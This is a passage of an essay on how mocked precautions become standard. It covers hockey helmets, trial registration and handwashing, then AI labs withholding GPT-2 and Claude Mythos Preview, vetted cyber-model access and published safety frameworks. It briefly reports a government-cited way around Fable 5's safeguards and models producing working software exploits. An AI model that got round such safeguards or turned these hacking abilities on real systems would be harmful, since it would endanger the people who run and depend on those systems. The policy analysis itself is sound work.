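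Several NHL players explained why they preferred to play without helmets. Gray, in *NHLers Oppose Mandatory Helmet Rule*, quotes Doug Wilson of Chicago, who had worn a helmet after some concussions but took it off as soon as he could because he thought he played better without it. The helmet rule applied only to players who had signed their first professional contract after 1 June 1979. The others could sign a waiver and continue without one. The list of players who signed doesn't reliably show who opposed helmets, since it includes Wayne Gretzky, who always wore one. By the 1996–97 season, only Craig MacTavish still played without a helmet, according to The Pink Puck.

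Tipping is only one possible reason for the rise in helmet use in the 1970s. Canadian amateur hockey had required helmets for young players since 1965, so each year's recruits were more used to them. Vintage Detroit's *A short, heads-up history of the Hockey helmet* also describes improvements in comfort, ventilation and visibility, and a model that General Electric sold at cost to promote safety. Both changes would have increased helmet use even if no player cared what the others wore.

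Goalkeepers' masks are a clearer case. Abramson reports that the league's other goalkeepers laughed when Jacques Plante first tried one, but then began wearing masks themselves, first in practice and later in games. By 1971, about eleven years after Plante's first attempt, only one goalkeeper still played without a mask, though no rule required one. This happened in the same league, with the same admiration for toughness, so mockery alone can't have kept players in other positions bareheaded for so long. Goalkeepers had more to gain, since players were shooting pucks towards their faces at over 100 miles an hour. They could also get used to a mask in practice before wearing it in front of a crowd.

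Some of the objections to helmets had some merit. Don Cherry, a coach who ridiculed the 1979 rule, predicted that players would use their sticks more dangerously if everyone had a helmet. Chong and Restrepo (2017), in *Regulatory Protective Measures and Risky Behavior*, tested a similar idea with visors, which other leagues required and the NHL did not. They compared players who wore a visor in every league with players who wore one only when required, and found that those forced to wear one took more risks. *Chasing the Cup*, a medical review, warns that head protection may have increased severe spinal injuries while reducing brain injuries, partly because players feel invincible. Helmets could still be well worth wearing, but the benefit b is smaller than a crash test would suggest.

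### Clinical trial registration, 1986 to 2005

A drug company that runs ten trials and publishes only the three with good results can make a useless drug look effective. Trial registration makes this harder by requiring researchers to enter each trial, and the outcome they plan to measure, in a public database before they recruit patients. Outsiders can then see which trials never produced a paper.

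In 1986 the Australian cancer researcher John Simes compared published trials of treatments for advanced ovarian cancer with trials that researchers had registered in advance. The published trials suggested that a combination of drugs helped women live longer than a single drug did, but in the registered trials the difference was not statistically significant. Simes called for an international register, but for years most trials went unregistered. A 1997 American law required registration for trials of drugs for serious diseases. The government opened a database, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but compliance was patchy.

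Companies objected mainly that registration would reveal their work to competitors, so the main obstacle was c, the loss to rivals. A company that registered early had little reason to fear looking timid. There is also no evidence that researchers privately wanted registration but wrongly thought their colleagues opposed it, and many had probably never thought much about it.

In June 2004 New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline, accusing it of hiding trials in which its antidepressant Paxil had failed to help children and teenagers. That September, the editors of leading medical journals, including *The New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Lancet* and *JAMA*, jointly announced that they would consider a trial that began recruiting after 1 July 2005 only if researchers had registered it before enrolling the first patient. Researchers had until 13 September 2005 to register trials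 already under way.

Deborah Zarin and colleagues, who ran ClinicalTrials.gov, counted 13,153 trials in the database in May 2005 and 22,714 in October, a rise of 73% in five months. The first 13,153 had taken more than five years to collect. Publication in a leading journal matters so much to researchers and drug companies that few would risk it by leaving a trial unregistered, whether to save an hour's paperwork or to keep a secret from a rival.

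The editors had faced a coordination problem too, because a journal that introduced the rule alone might have lost important trials to its competitors. They removed that risk by announcing the rule together, with a common date, before any of them had to turn a paper away. About a dozen people did this, whereas nineteen years of trying to persuade thousands of research teams one at a time had achieved little.

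Researchers did not always register their trials properly. Sylvain Mathieu and colleagues found that fewer than half of 323 trials published in 2008 had been registered before they ended and with a clearly stated main outcome. In almost a third of the properly registered trials, the main outcome in the paper differed from the one in the register. A gatekeeper can produce a sudden jump in adoption, but the editors seem to have checked whether trials were registered more carefully than they checked the contents of the registrations.

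### Handwashing, 1847 to the 1880s

In the 1840s, Vienna's General Hospital had two maternity clinics. Doctors and medical students worked in one, and midwives in the other. According to Ignaz Semmelweis's 1861 book, 11.4% of the mothers in the doctors' clinic died in 1846, compared with 2.8% in the midwives'. Most of the deaths were from childbed fever.

Semmelweis, a Hungarian assistant in the doctors' clinic, worked out a likely reason in the spring of 1847. A colleague had died after a student's knife cut him during an autopsy, and the colleague's symptoms resembled those of the mothers. Doctors and students often came to the clinic straight from dissecting corpses, but midwives did no dissections. Semmelweis concluded that the doctors and students carried something from the corpses on their hands, and in May he had everyone wash their hands in a chlorine solution. In 1848, 45 of the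 clinic's 3,556 mothers died, or 1.3%, about the same as in the midwives' clinic. At the 1846 rate, about 405 would have died.

It is hard to think of a better precaution than handwashing by Learned Hand's comparison of burden and expected harm. It took a few minutes and caused some sore skin, and it seems to have prevented about 360 deaths a year in a single clinic. Neither expense nor competition can explain why most of Europe's obstetricians ignored it for decades.

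Many doctors sincerely thought Semmelweis was wrong, and the evidence available in 1850 could reasonably have left them unconvinced. Doctors generally blamed childbed fever on several causes, including bad air and the mother's own constitution, while he insisted on one. Nobody could see what doctors were supposedly carrying on their hands, and hospitals where doctors rarely touched corpses had outbreaks too. He answered that other decaying matter could also carry the disease, but he published no full account for fourteen years, so many critics knew only a cruder version of his theory. Some also pointed out that death rates in maternity wards had always gone up and down.

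Accepting Semmelweis's theory was also painful because it meant that doctors had been killing their patients. Gustav Michaelis, an obstetrician in Kiel, adopted chlorine washing and concluded that he had probably infected a cousin who had died after childbirth. He killed himself in 1848. Semmelweis later made the accusation openly, in letters that called his opponents murderers. Doctors may therefore have resisted chlorine washing more because it meant admitting guilt than because it seemed overly cautious.

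Semmelweis lost his post in 1849, but this is poor evidence that people are punished for caution. He was at odds with the head of the clinic, who had his own explanation for the falling death rate, and the hospital's politics were bitter after the revolution of 1848. Several of Vienna's most eminent doctors supported him and didn't lose their positions for it, though their backing was not enough for him to keep his.

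Obstetricians accepted disinfection once they had a better theory of why it worked. Joseph Lister published his results with antiseptic surgery in 1867, and in 1879 Louis Pasteur identified a bacterium in women with childbed fever. Disinfection became routine in maternity hospitals during the 1880s, more than thirty years after Semmelweis introduced it and well after his death in 1865. Even now, health workers often skip cleaning their hands, though nearly all of them would agree that they should do it. Vicki Erasmus and colleagues reviewed 96 studies of hospitals in 2010 and found that, in the median study, health workers cleaned their hands on only 40% of the occasions when they should have.

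### What brought the others in

| Precaution | Main cost of going first | What led most others to adopt it | Time taken | Evidence of misjudged opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission secrecy | Losing credit for discoveries | War, then journal editors and a review committee | About 16 months from Szilard's letter to Joliot-Curie | Some, in Paris |
| Limits on recombinant DNA | Delayed experiments, public controversy | A respected group, then a funder's rules | 3 years from the vote to the guidelines | None known |
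| Hockey helmets | Ridicule, discomfort, possible handicap | Injuries, better helmets and new players, then a mandate | 11 years from Masterton's death to the mandate | Suggestive, but nobody measured it |
| Trial registration | Revealing plans to competitors | Journal editors | 19 years from Simes's proposal, 1 from the announcement | None known |
| Handwashing | Conflict with superiors, admitting harm to patients | A new theory of disease | More than 30 years | None known |

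Adoption was fastest where a few people could decide for everyone. Breit needed some journal editors to agree, and the medical editors needed only to agree among themselves. Hockey players and obstetricians decided individually and took much longer. Under Premise 5, adoption should come in a rush as each adopter makes it easier for the next to follow, but the registration figures show thousands of researchers responding to the same deadline. The spread of goalkeepers' masks fits the premise best, though it still took about eleven years.

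A shock was rarely enough to make a precaution standard. Masterton's death persuaded at least one of his former teammates to wear a helmet, but three years later more than 90% of players still didn't wear one. Awrey's vow shows how quickly the effect of an injury can fade. The outbreak of war led physicists in the warring countries to stop publishing, but those in neutral America continued until a committee was set up to stop them. The lawsuit over Paxil may have strengthened the editors' position, but they already had a rule ready to announce. Shocks seem to work best when somebody has already designed the precaution and has the power to require it.

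Respected scientists could speed the adoption of a precaution if they visibly gave something up themselves. Paul Berg's group did this in 1974, when it called for a pause on some recombinant DNA experiments, including its members' own. Leo Szilard, a physicist without a job, didn't get the same hearing in 1939 when he proposed keeping fission research secret. At an AI lab, a two-person rule for accessing model weights might therefore look less paranoid if the researcher who accesses them most often proposed it.

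People disagreed about the danger in all of these cases except perhaps trial registration, where the argument was more about commercial interests. Good evidence that people misjudged their peers' opinions is much rarer. Joliot-Curie's team underestimated how many physicists would cooperate. Eagleson and *Newsweek* described players who privately wanted a rule, but nobody asked those players what they thought the others wanted. The helmet story is probably an example of people hiding their true preferences, as is often claimed, but it supports premise 3 less than its fame suggests.

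We can't use these five cases to estimate how often a mocked precaution deserves to be adopted, because people remember the ones that were adopted. Suppose that professions mock 100 precautions, of which 20 are sound and 80 are pointless. If 12 of the sound ones and 8 of the pointless ones become routine, someone who studies only routine precautions will find that 60% of them were sound, although only 20% of all the mocked precautions were. Semmelweis is famous because he was right, while few people now know the names of the doctors of his time who urged precautions against bad air.

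Some precautions become standard and then prove stricter than necessary, but that doesn't always make them mistakes. When biologists halted some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, they could not have known what the tests of the late 1970s would find, and the halt gave them time to find out. NASA made a similar choice when it quarantined the first astronauts to return from the Moon in case they brought back something infectious, which most scientists thought very unlikely. NASA kept the quarantine for three landings, found no sign of life in the samples or the crews, and dropped it before Apollo 15.

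## Withholding a model from the public, 2019 to 2026

In February 2019, OpenAI faced a choice like NASA's. It had trained a language model, GPT-2, to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. Given an opening sentence, the model could often continue with a page of plausible prose. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse, but could not tell how likely that was.

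OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) says the organisation withheld the full model's 1.5 billion weights, the training data and the training code. OpenAI instead published a paper and a model less than a tenth of the size. It called this an experiment and admitted it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew other groups could build a copy, and hoped to limit who did so first while researchers discussed what they should publish.

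The delay gained by withholding GPT-2 depended on the cost of reproducing it. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, estimated that this would take about $50,000 to rent 80 graphics processors for a month, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. That would hold up small organisations, but a government trying to swing a foreign election could easily afford it. Howard still saw a case for the delay, because people who find a security flaw in software normally warn those affected before publishing the details. But he thought the best defence against machine-written propaganda would come from large numbers of people using the same tools. He wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI should release the model.

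### What the field thought of it

According to Howard, most academic specialists in language processing thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was keeping it secret to get into the news. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, called the decision fear-mongering and a publicity stunt. Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine-learning research at Nvidia, argued that withholding the model would hurt students and poorly funded academics while hardly slowing anyone malicious. The Next Web collected reactions from Twitter, including one from Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, who joked that every new human could also spread fake news and asked whether people should stop making babies. Matt Gardner, a language researcher, complained that journalists had got early access to the results but no researcher he knew of had seen the large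 model.

When OpenAI withheld GPT-2, its peers clearly thought less of it for the precaution. The insiders who described life at the labs gave no example of such a reaction. Apart from LeCun's joke, though, the critics mostly accused OpenAI of secrecy and attention-seeking, not timidity, much as British physicists had suspected Szilard of wanting money.

OpenAI's standing also rose with some people. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recalled that people who worked on AI policy mostly welcomed the attempt to develop publishing norms, even if this model wasn't especially risky. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* recounts that in June OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, presented the approach to Congress as a prototype for responsible norms. A lab that cared as much about its standing with legislators as with researchers could have gained more than it lost.

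### A cascade that stopped

From May, OpenAI called its approach "staged release" and published larger versions of GPT-2 one at a time. Others copied it. OpenAI reported in August that Hugging Face, a company that builds language software, had decided not to release a large GPT-2 model. A team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had released only the smaller versions of its own text generator, and the startup AI21 Labs had done the same with its generator. Connor Leahy, an independent researcher, announced that he had rebuilt GPT-2 and would publish it in defiance of OpenAI. According to CSET, he then talked to OpenAI and other researchers, changed his mind and kept the model private. By August, it might have seemed that the practice was starting to spread.

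By then, however, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a model more than five times as large, so withholding the original offered less protection each month. In November OpenAI released the full model and published what it had learned. In a survey by researchers at Cornell, people gave the full model's writing a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version already available. Another group of partners had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's output, a rate the company considered too low to rely on. But OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it acknowledged that it couldn't know of every threat.

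The Decoder concludes that the feared harms never occurred, probably in part because people already had alternatives. This suggests the precaution was unnecessary, but it could still have been reasonable, since OpenAI, like the biologists in 1974, could not have known the outcome.

People have mostly remembered GPT-2 as a false alarm. In *Be skeptical of OpenAI's rogue hacker agent story* (2026), Thickstun used it to warn that investors hear OpenAI's claims about the danger of AI as claims about its power. Clark took a kinder view in a 2024 essay quoted by Willison (2024), comparing the decision to withhold the model to a trader being right about the future but wrong about the timing. By then, Willison noted, anyone could train a model like GPT-2 for around $20, about one five-thousandth of Howard's upper estimate.

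After GPT-2, labs rarely kept the public from using a finished model because of its dangers. They tested their models, added safeguards and then let the public use them. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* reports finding no case of a major developer withholding a model for this reason between GPT-2 and April 2026. Keeping weights private became normal at some labs, where it also protected something they could sell. OpenAI gave customers access to its next model, GPT-3, through its own servers without releasing the weights, while Meta published the weights of its LLaMA models.

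### Claude Mythos Preview

Clark had left OpenAI in 2020 and co-founded Anthropic, which revived the idea. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that the company did not plan to release to the public. Anthropic thought it surpassed all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could look for flaws in their own systems before attackers found them. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source software groups.

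The evidence for withholding Mythos Preview was much more concrete than OpenAI's had been in 2019. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let attackers crash any machine running the system by connecting to it. Another flaw was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. Developers have since fixed both.

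An attacker also needs a way to use a flaw, called an exploit. According to Anthropic figures reported by The Decoder, the company's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts in a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, while Mythos Preview produced 181.

Outsiders confirmed part of this. According to Scientific American, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body with early access, found that the model succeeded at expert-level hacking tasks 73% of the time. No model could complete those tasks before April 2025. However, the systems it attacked had almost no defences, and Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared its success to scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper. He still called Mythos "a big deal". Peter Swire, a professor at Georgia Tech, said that many of his colleagues thought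 the model was about what they had expected.

Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who specialises in the safety of AI systems, objected to the missing error rates. A tool that reports 10,000 flaws is a great help if 9,000 are real but a nuisance if only 1,000 are. A few flaws that developers have fixed can't show which is the case. The objection has less force against the Firefox result, since a working exploit proves that the flaw is real.

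Other critics thought the restriction was pointless or harmful. *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* (Nolan, 2026) describes a test in which the security firm AISLE found that small, free models could have detected several of the flaws Mythos Preview had found. But AISLE had shown those models the faulty sections of code, whereas Mythos Preview had searched whole programs. Some developers of open-source software wanted Anthropic to release the model so that every defender could use it. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab was struck by how much depended on the judgement of a few private companies that don't answer to the public.

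Sam Altman questioned Anthropic's motives and accused it of "fear-based marketing". Chollet had said much the same in 2019 about Altman's own organisation.

### Was OpenAI copying Anthropic?

On 14 April, a week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, which only vetted security specialists could use. Willison (2026) read it as OpenAI's answer to Mythos, though he noted that it was part of a programme OpenAI had started in February.

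OpenAI announced a plan for tiered access four months before Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, and began to apply it two months before. In December, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) promised that the company would "soon" offer customers working on cyberdefence tiered access to enhanced abilities. On 5 February, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) opened the programme and invited security teams to apply for "even more cyber capable or permissive models".

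Anthropic may still have affected OpenAI's timing. On 9 April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI was finalising a security product for a small set of partners. By then Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks, and Nolan relays a report that Anthropic had warned American officials about the model at least a month earlier. OpenAI could have heard about it and hurried, though it is very unlikely to have heard as early as December.

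OpenAI also limited access to GPT-Rosalind, a biology model for drug discovery that it introduced on 16 April, nine days after Anthropic's announcement. Work on such a specialised model almost certainly began before that announcement, but it is less clear when OpenAI decided to restrict access. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) mentions a warning about bioweapons from June 2025, so the company had been worried about biology for some time.

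The two companies also restricted access differently. GPT-5.4-Cyber was a version of GPT-5.4 that refused fewer requests, and the public could already use the ordinary GPT-5.4. OpenAI had therefore loosened the rules for some people without tightening them for anyone else, whereas Anthropic had kept a whole new model from nearly everyone. Axios first reported that OpenAI would release its next general model in the same staggered way as Anthropic, but later corrected its story.

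OpenAI argued against Anthropic's approach. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the company wrote that it was neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams to its programme. It also considered its existing safeguards good enough for broad release of its current models, and expected versions of them to be enough for more powerful ones. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) quotes OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin as saying that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity.

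The events of April 2026 are therefore poor evidence for premise 5, that visible adoption by a few labs leads the rest to follow. Anthropic's main rival had planned its vetted access independently and did not copy Anthropic's more drastic step of withholding a general model.

### Wider access and a government order

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) reports that the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and that about 150 new organisations would join them. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. It wanted to release such abilities to everyone, but wrote that it had not yet built strong enough safeguards and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either.

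About a week later, Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Hundreds of millions of people could use Fable 5, which had safeguards that the company called substantially more effective than those of any earlier model. Testers had spent thousands of hours trying to get past them, and none had found a method that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks. Anthropic reasoned that the safeguards made Fable 5's risks comparable to those of models already in use across the industry. That is partly an appeal to common practice, as was the tug owner's defence that hardly anyone else supplied radios.

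The American government intervened three days after the models became available. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), an order received on 12 June barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model. To comply, the company switched both models off for every customer. It believed officials were reacting to a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but said the demonstration it had reviewed exposed only a few minor flaws that were already known. It said other public models could find them too, and named OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as one with the same level of ability. Anthropic supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

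The order shows how quickly a government can take such decisions away from a lab. It also makes later cases harder to use as evidence about norms, because a lab that limits access after such an order may be more concerned about another order than about its peers.

By the autumn, both labs were running vetted access as a regular service. OpenAI had added GPT-5.5-Cyber. Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access For Cyber With GPT-5.5 And GPT-5.5-Cyber Launch* describes it as more permissive than GPT-5.5 and meant for a smaller group of highly verified defenders. On 11 September, OpenAI opened GPT-Rosalind to eligible organisations worldwide, with published prices from October, according to an update to its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). On 6 October, Anthropic expanded its verification programme to three tiers. Qualifying security teams could apply to use its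 most capable models, including Mythos 5.1, with fewer requests blocked.

By December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI routinely checked who customers were before giving them models with weaker safeguards against hacking. Withholding a general model from the public was not standard, even at Anthropic, which had released Fable 5 nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview. Customer checks at two companies also don't amount to an industry standard, and a developer that publishes its weights can't vet users at all. OpenAI had predicted in February that many models with these hacking skills, some with public weights, would soon be widely available.

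### What was different in 2026

The benefit b in the rule for adopting a measure, b > k + c + r·q, had clearly risen. In 2019 OpenAI had worried about what people might do with fluent text, while in 2026 the labs could count flaws and working exploits. OpenAI's timing fits this explanation well. It announced its plan for tiered access in December 2025, after its models' success rate in a standard type of hacking exercise rose from 27% in August to 76% in November.

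The cost to the lab, k + c, had probably fallen by 2026. In 2019 OpenAI was a nonprofit research group with no restricted product to sell, and withholding its model lost it some of the credit that researchers get for sharing their work. In 2026 limited access could bring in money. Once their free use ran out, Anthropic's partners would pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) that Mythos Preview read and $125 per million it wrote. These models also need a great deal of computing power, and a lab that is short of it loses less by turning customers away.

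It is less clear whether the reputational harm, r·q, had fallen. Howard described the AI community of 2019 as usually extremely open about sharing trained models, so OpenAI was breaking a norm. By 2026 several leading labs had kept their weights private for years, and people were arguing about who could use Mythos Preview, not whether outsiders could download it. That should have lowered q, the share of peers who would disapprove, but Altman's remark shows that the mockery had not stopped.

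The years between the two episodes help separate these causes. By 2021, OpenAI routinely kept its weights private, and companies were paying to use its models. If a weaker openness norm or a paying market had been enough, labs would probably have restricted a powerful model between 2020 and 2025. Instead, they started when their models became good at hacking. Stronger evidence of danger therefore seems necessary, although the market may have made that evidence much easier to act on.

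### The case that it was marketing

There is a good case that Anthropic's restriction was commercial positioning. A company that calls a model too dangerous to sell is also telling customers that it is powerful. The partners included some of the largest companies in the world, and free use gave them time to build the model into their work before paying for it. Many of the people who repeated the warning also had something to gain. Swire pointed out that security companies and corporate security chiefs have good reason to dwell on the worst possibilities, and Martin said that organisations rarely lose money by predicting calamity. Critics had the same theory about GPT-2. KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) describes the suspicion that OpenAI withheld the model because it knew reporters would write more about a dangerous one.

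In Anthropic's defence, it briefed the government well before it told the public, which it had little reason to do if it only wanted publicity. It also gave up revenue by not selling Mythos Preview to everyone. An outside institute tested the model, and developers fixed real flaws that it had found. OpenAI had a strong incentive to call the danger exaggerated, but it had been preparing for similar risks since the previous year. Frightening people would also have been a risky way to win customers. Anthropic warned in April of severe consequences for national security, and in June an order on national security grounds forced it to switch off its two newest models. Although the warnings can't have reassured officials, nobody has shown that they led to the order.

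A warning can be both profitable and true. The Decoder quotes Willison as saying that "too dangerous to release" is a great way to build buzz, but that he expected the caution was warranted in this case. The evidence about the flaws supports him, and would do so even if Anthropic's motives had been entirely commercial.

The marketing theory, if true, also weakens the explanation from embarrassment. If withholding a model impresses customers, a lab doesn't need courage to go first, and premise 2 is wrong about this kind of precaution. Premise 2 could still be right about precautions that customers never notice, such as the two-person rule.

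## Published safety frameworks: how they spread and how they were weakened

If labs adopt a precaution after seeing a few rivals adopt it, safety frameworks should have spread sooner than precautions inside a data centre, because rivals can easily read a published framework. Publishing one is also easy at first, because most of the burden comes later, and only if the lab's models turn out to be dangerous.

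### What a framework promises

Anthropic promised in its framework to apply stricter safeguards to any model that could significantly help someone with a science degree make and use weapons of mass destruction. When the company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached this threshold, it tightened the security of the model's weights and added classifiers, programs that scan users' questions and the model's answers and block material that could help someone build such a weapon.

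According to METR, frameworks most often cover help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before release for a model that reaches its "High" threshold, and during development for one that reaches "Critical". xAI and Magic, which builds coding models, rely heavily on test scores. Outsiders can check a score more easily than a phrase like "significantly help", but a test may not measure what makes a model dangerous.

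### Who moved whom

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It hoped to start what it calls a "race to the top", in which other companies would introduce similar policies. Anthropic (2026) counted the effort as a success because OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have had reasons besides Anthropic's example for publishing their frameworks. METR was publicly promoting the idea, and the British government had asked leading labs to set out their safety policies before a summit it hosted in November 2023. OpenAI published its framework that December. Google DeepMind published its own eight months after Anthropic and four days before the next summit, in Seoul, so it seems to have been preparing for the summit more than imitating Anthropic.

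At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, sixteen companies pledged to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined the pledge later. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the ten days before the Paris summit or as it opened.

| Date | What happened | Companies with a framework | Likeliest push |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic published the first | 1 | METR's idea and Anthropic's own strategy |
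| December 2023 | OpenAI followed | 2 | Imitation, or the British government's request |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind followed, and sixteen companies made the Seoul pledge | 3 | A summit |
| Spring 2025 | Most of the pledgers had published, xAI only in draft | 12 | The Paris deadline |
| December 2025 | METR made its latest count | 12 | None |
| January 2026 | California's law took effect | No later count | Law |

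There is no sign that customers pushed companies to adopt frameworks. A shared deadline explains the rise from three frameworks to twelve better than tipping, in which each adoption makes the next easier. A deadline also better explains the rise in trial registration when medical journals made researchers register their trials. Adoption stalled after the deadline. At least eight of the twenty companies that had made the pledge still had no framework in December 2025, although twelve competitors had shown them how to write one. If tipping were at work, some of the eight should have adopted one in the months after the deadline.

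Labs published safety frameworks before they restricted who could access their model weights. Anthropic's framework came twenty months before its new security controls, and OpenAI's came about a year before its response to DeepSeek. We would expect this order if labs care about looking careful to the public, but we would also expect it if they did the easier work first, because writing a document takes much less work than putting 100 security controls in place.

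### The state laws

California's Senate Bill 53 made it mandatory to publish a safety framework. In the passage METR quotes, the law requires the framework to describe how the developer defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk, but lets the developer choose those thresholds. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a little more specific. Companies that sign it must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

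New York's RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. The news site The Paypers reported in November 2026 that New York's law will apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the Illinois law is the first state law to require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits, starting in 2028.

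California's law also holds a lab to whatever it wrote in its safety framework, which gives its lawyers a reason to prefer vague commitments. Suppose one lab promises to stop training any model that reaches a threshold, while another promises to "consider appropriate measures". If both labs have a model that reaches the threshold and carry on training it, only the first has broken its promise and therefore the law. Independent audits would strengthen the reason to choose the vaguer wording.

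Anthropic keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and meets legal requirements through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic was the first company to separate the two. Calvin also objected that the compliance framework is weaker and places no binding limits on models the company uses internally. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility.

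### Promises that depend on rivals

Labs had left themselves ways out of their promises before any of these laws took effect. A clause in OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company lower its safeguards against a danger if it has rigorously confirmed that another developer released a model posing that danger without comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, OpenAI must publicly acknowledge it, and OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's. The blog AI Lab Watch quotes the clause in full.

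Google DeepMind's framework had a looser version, in which the company wrote that its adoption of the measures "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Anthropic's framework at the time also allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival proceeded without safeguards, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. In that case, Anthropic promised to press the US government to act.

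This reasoning makes sense for one lab. If anyone can already get help with a biological weapon from a careless company's model, another company achieves much less by refusing the same request. But safeguards can weaken across the industry when several labs reason this way. Suppose two labs have safeguards rated 10, and a newcomer releases an equally capable model with safeguards rated 4. If the two labs had committed only to staying ahead of the newcomer, both could drop to 5 without breaking their commitments. The average across the three labs would fall from 8 to 4.7.

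Precautions can also weaken this way, starting with the least careful lab rather than the most committed one. OpenAI's condition about overall risk ought to prevent this, since halving the safeguards on a widely used model would expose many more people to the danger. However, OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the condition.

Other restrictions weakened without any such clause. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses of their models but gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. Each reversal may have made the next one less shocking, but defence contracts are valuable enough to explain all four.

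### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's original promise was unusually strong. The company had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version that dropped this commitment.

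Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Of the industry-wide measures, it says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

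In its announcement, Anthropic also blamed "an anti-regulatory political climate" and the difficulty of meeting the highest requirements alone, citing RAND's judgement that level 5 security was not yet possible. Another reason was that it had proved hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

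Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act together. Its experience supports Eliezer Yudkowsky's prediction that the signs of dangerous AI would stay too debatable to persuade them. An unclear threshold is also a poor trigger for a pause, because the lab has to stop based on evidence that its rivals can reasonably dismiss.

Some promises in the new policy depend on what rivals do. They mostly concern what Anthropic calls highly capable models, roughly those that could produce two years of AI progress, at the recent pace, in one year.

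| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses the lead |
| Every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case | To delay as needed until it matches them |
| One competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

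None of these promises requires a pause in a close race with one careless rival, the situation Anthropic said it was worried about. The promise in the second row has the highest possible threshold because it applies only after every relevant competitor has acted. A single lab like H, which never adopts the precaution, would keep it from applying.

The last promise comes closest to premise 5, because it commits Anthropic to copy good ideas. It could apply to a two-person rule, but only if Anthropic had strong evidence that the competitor used one, and labs mostly keep their security secret.

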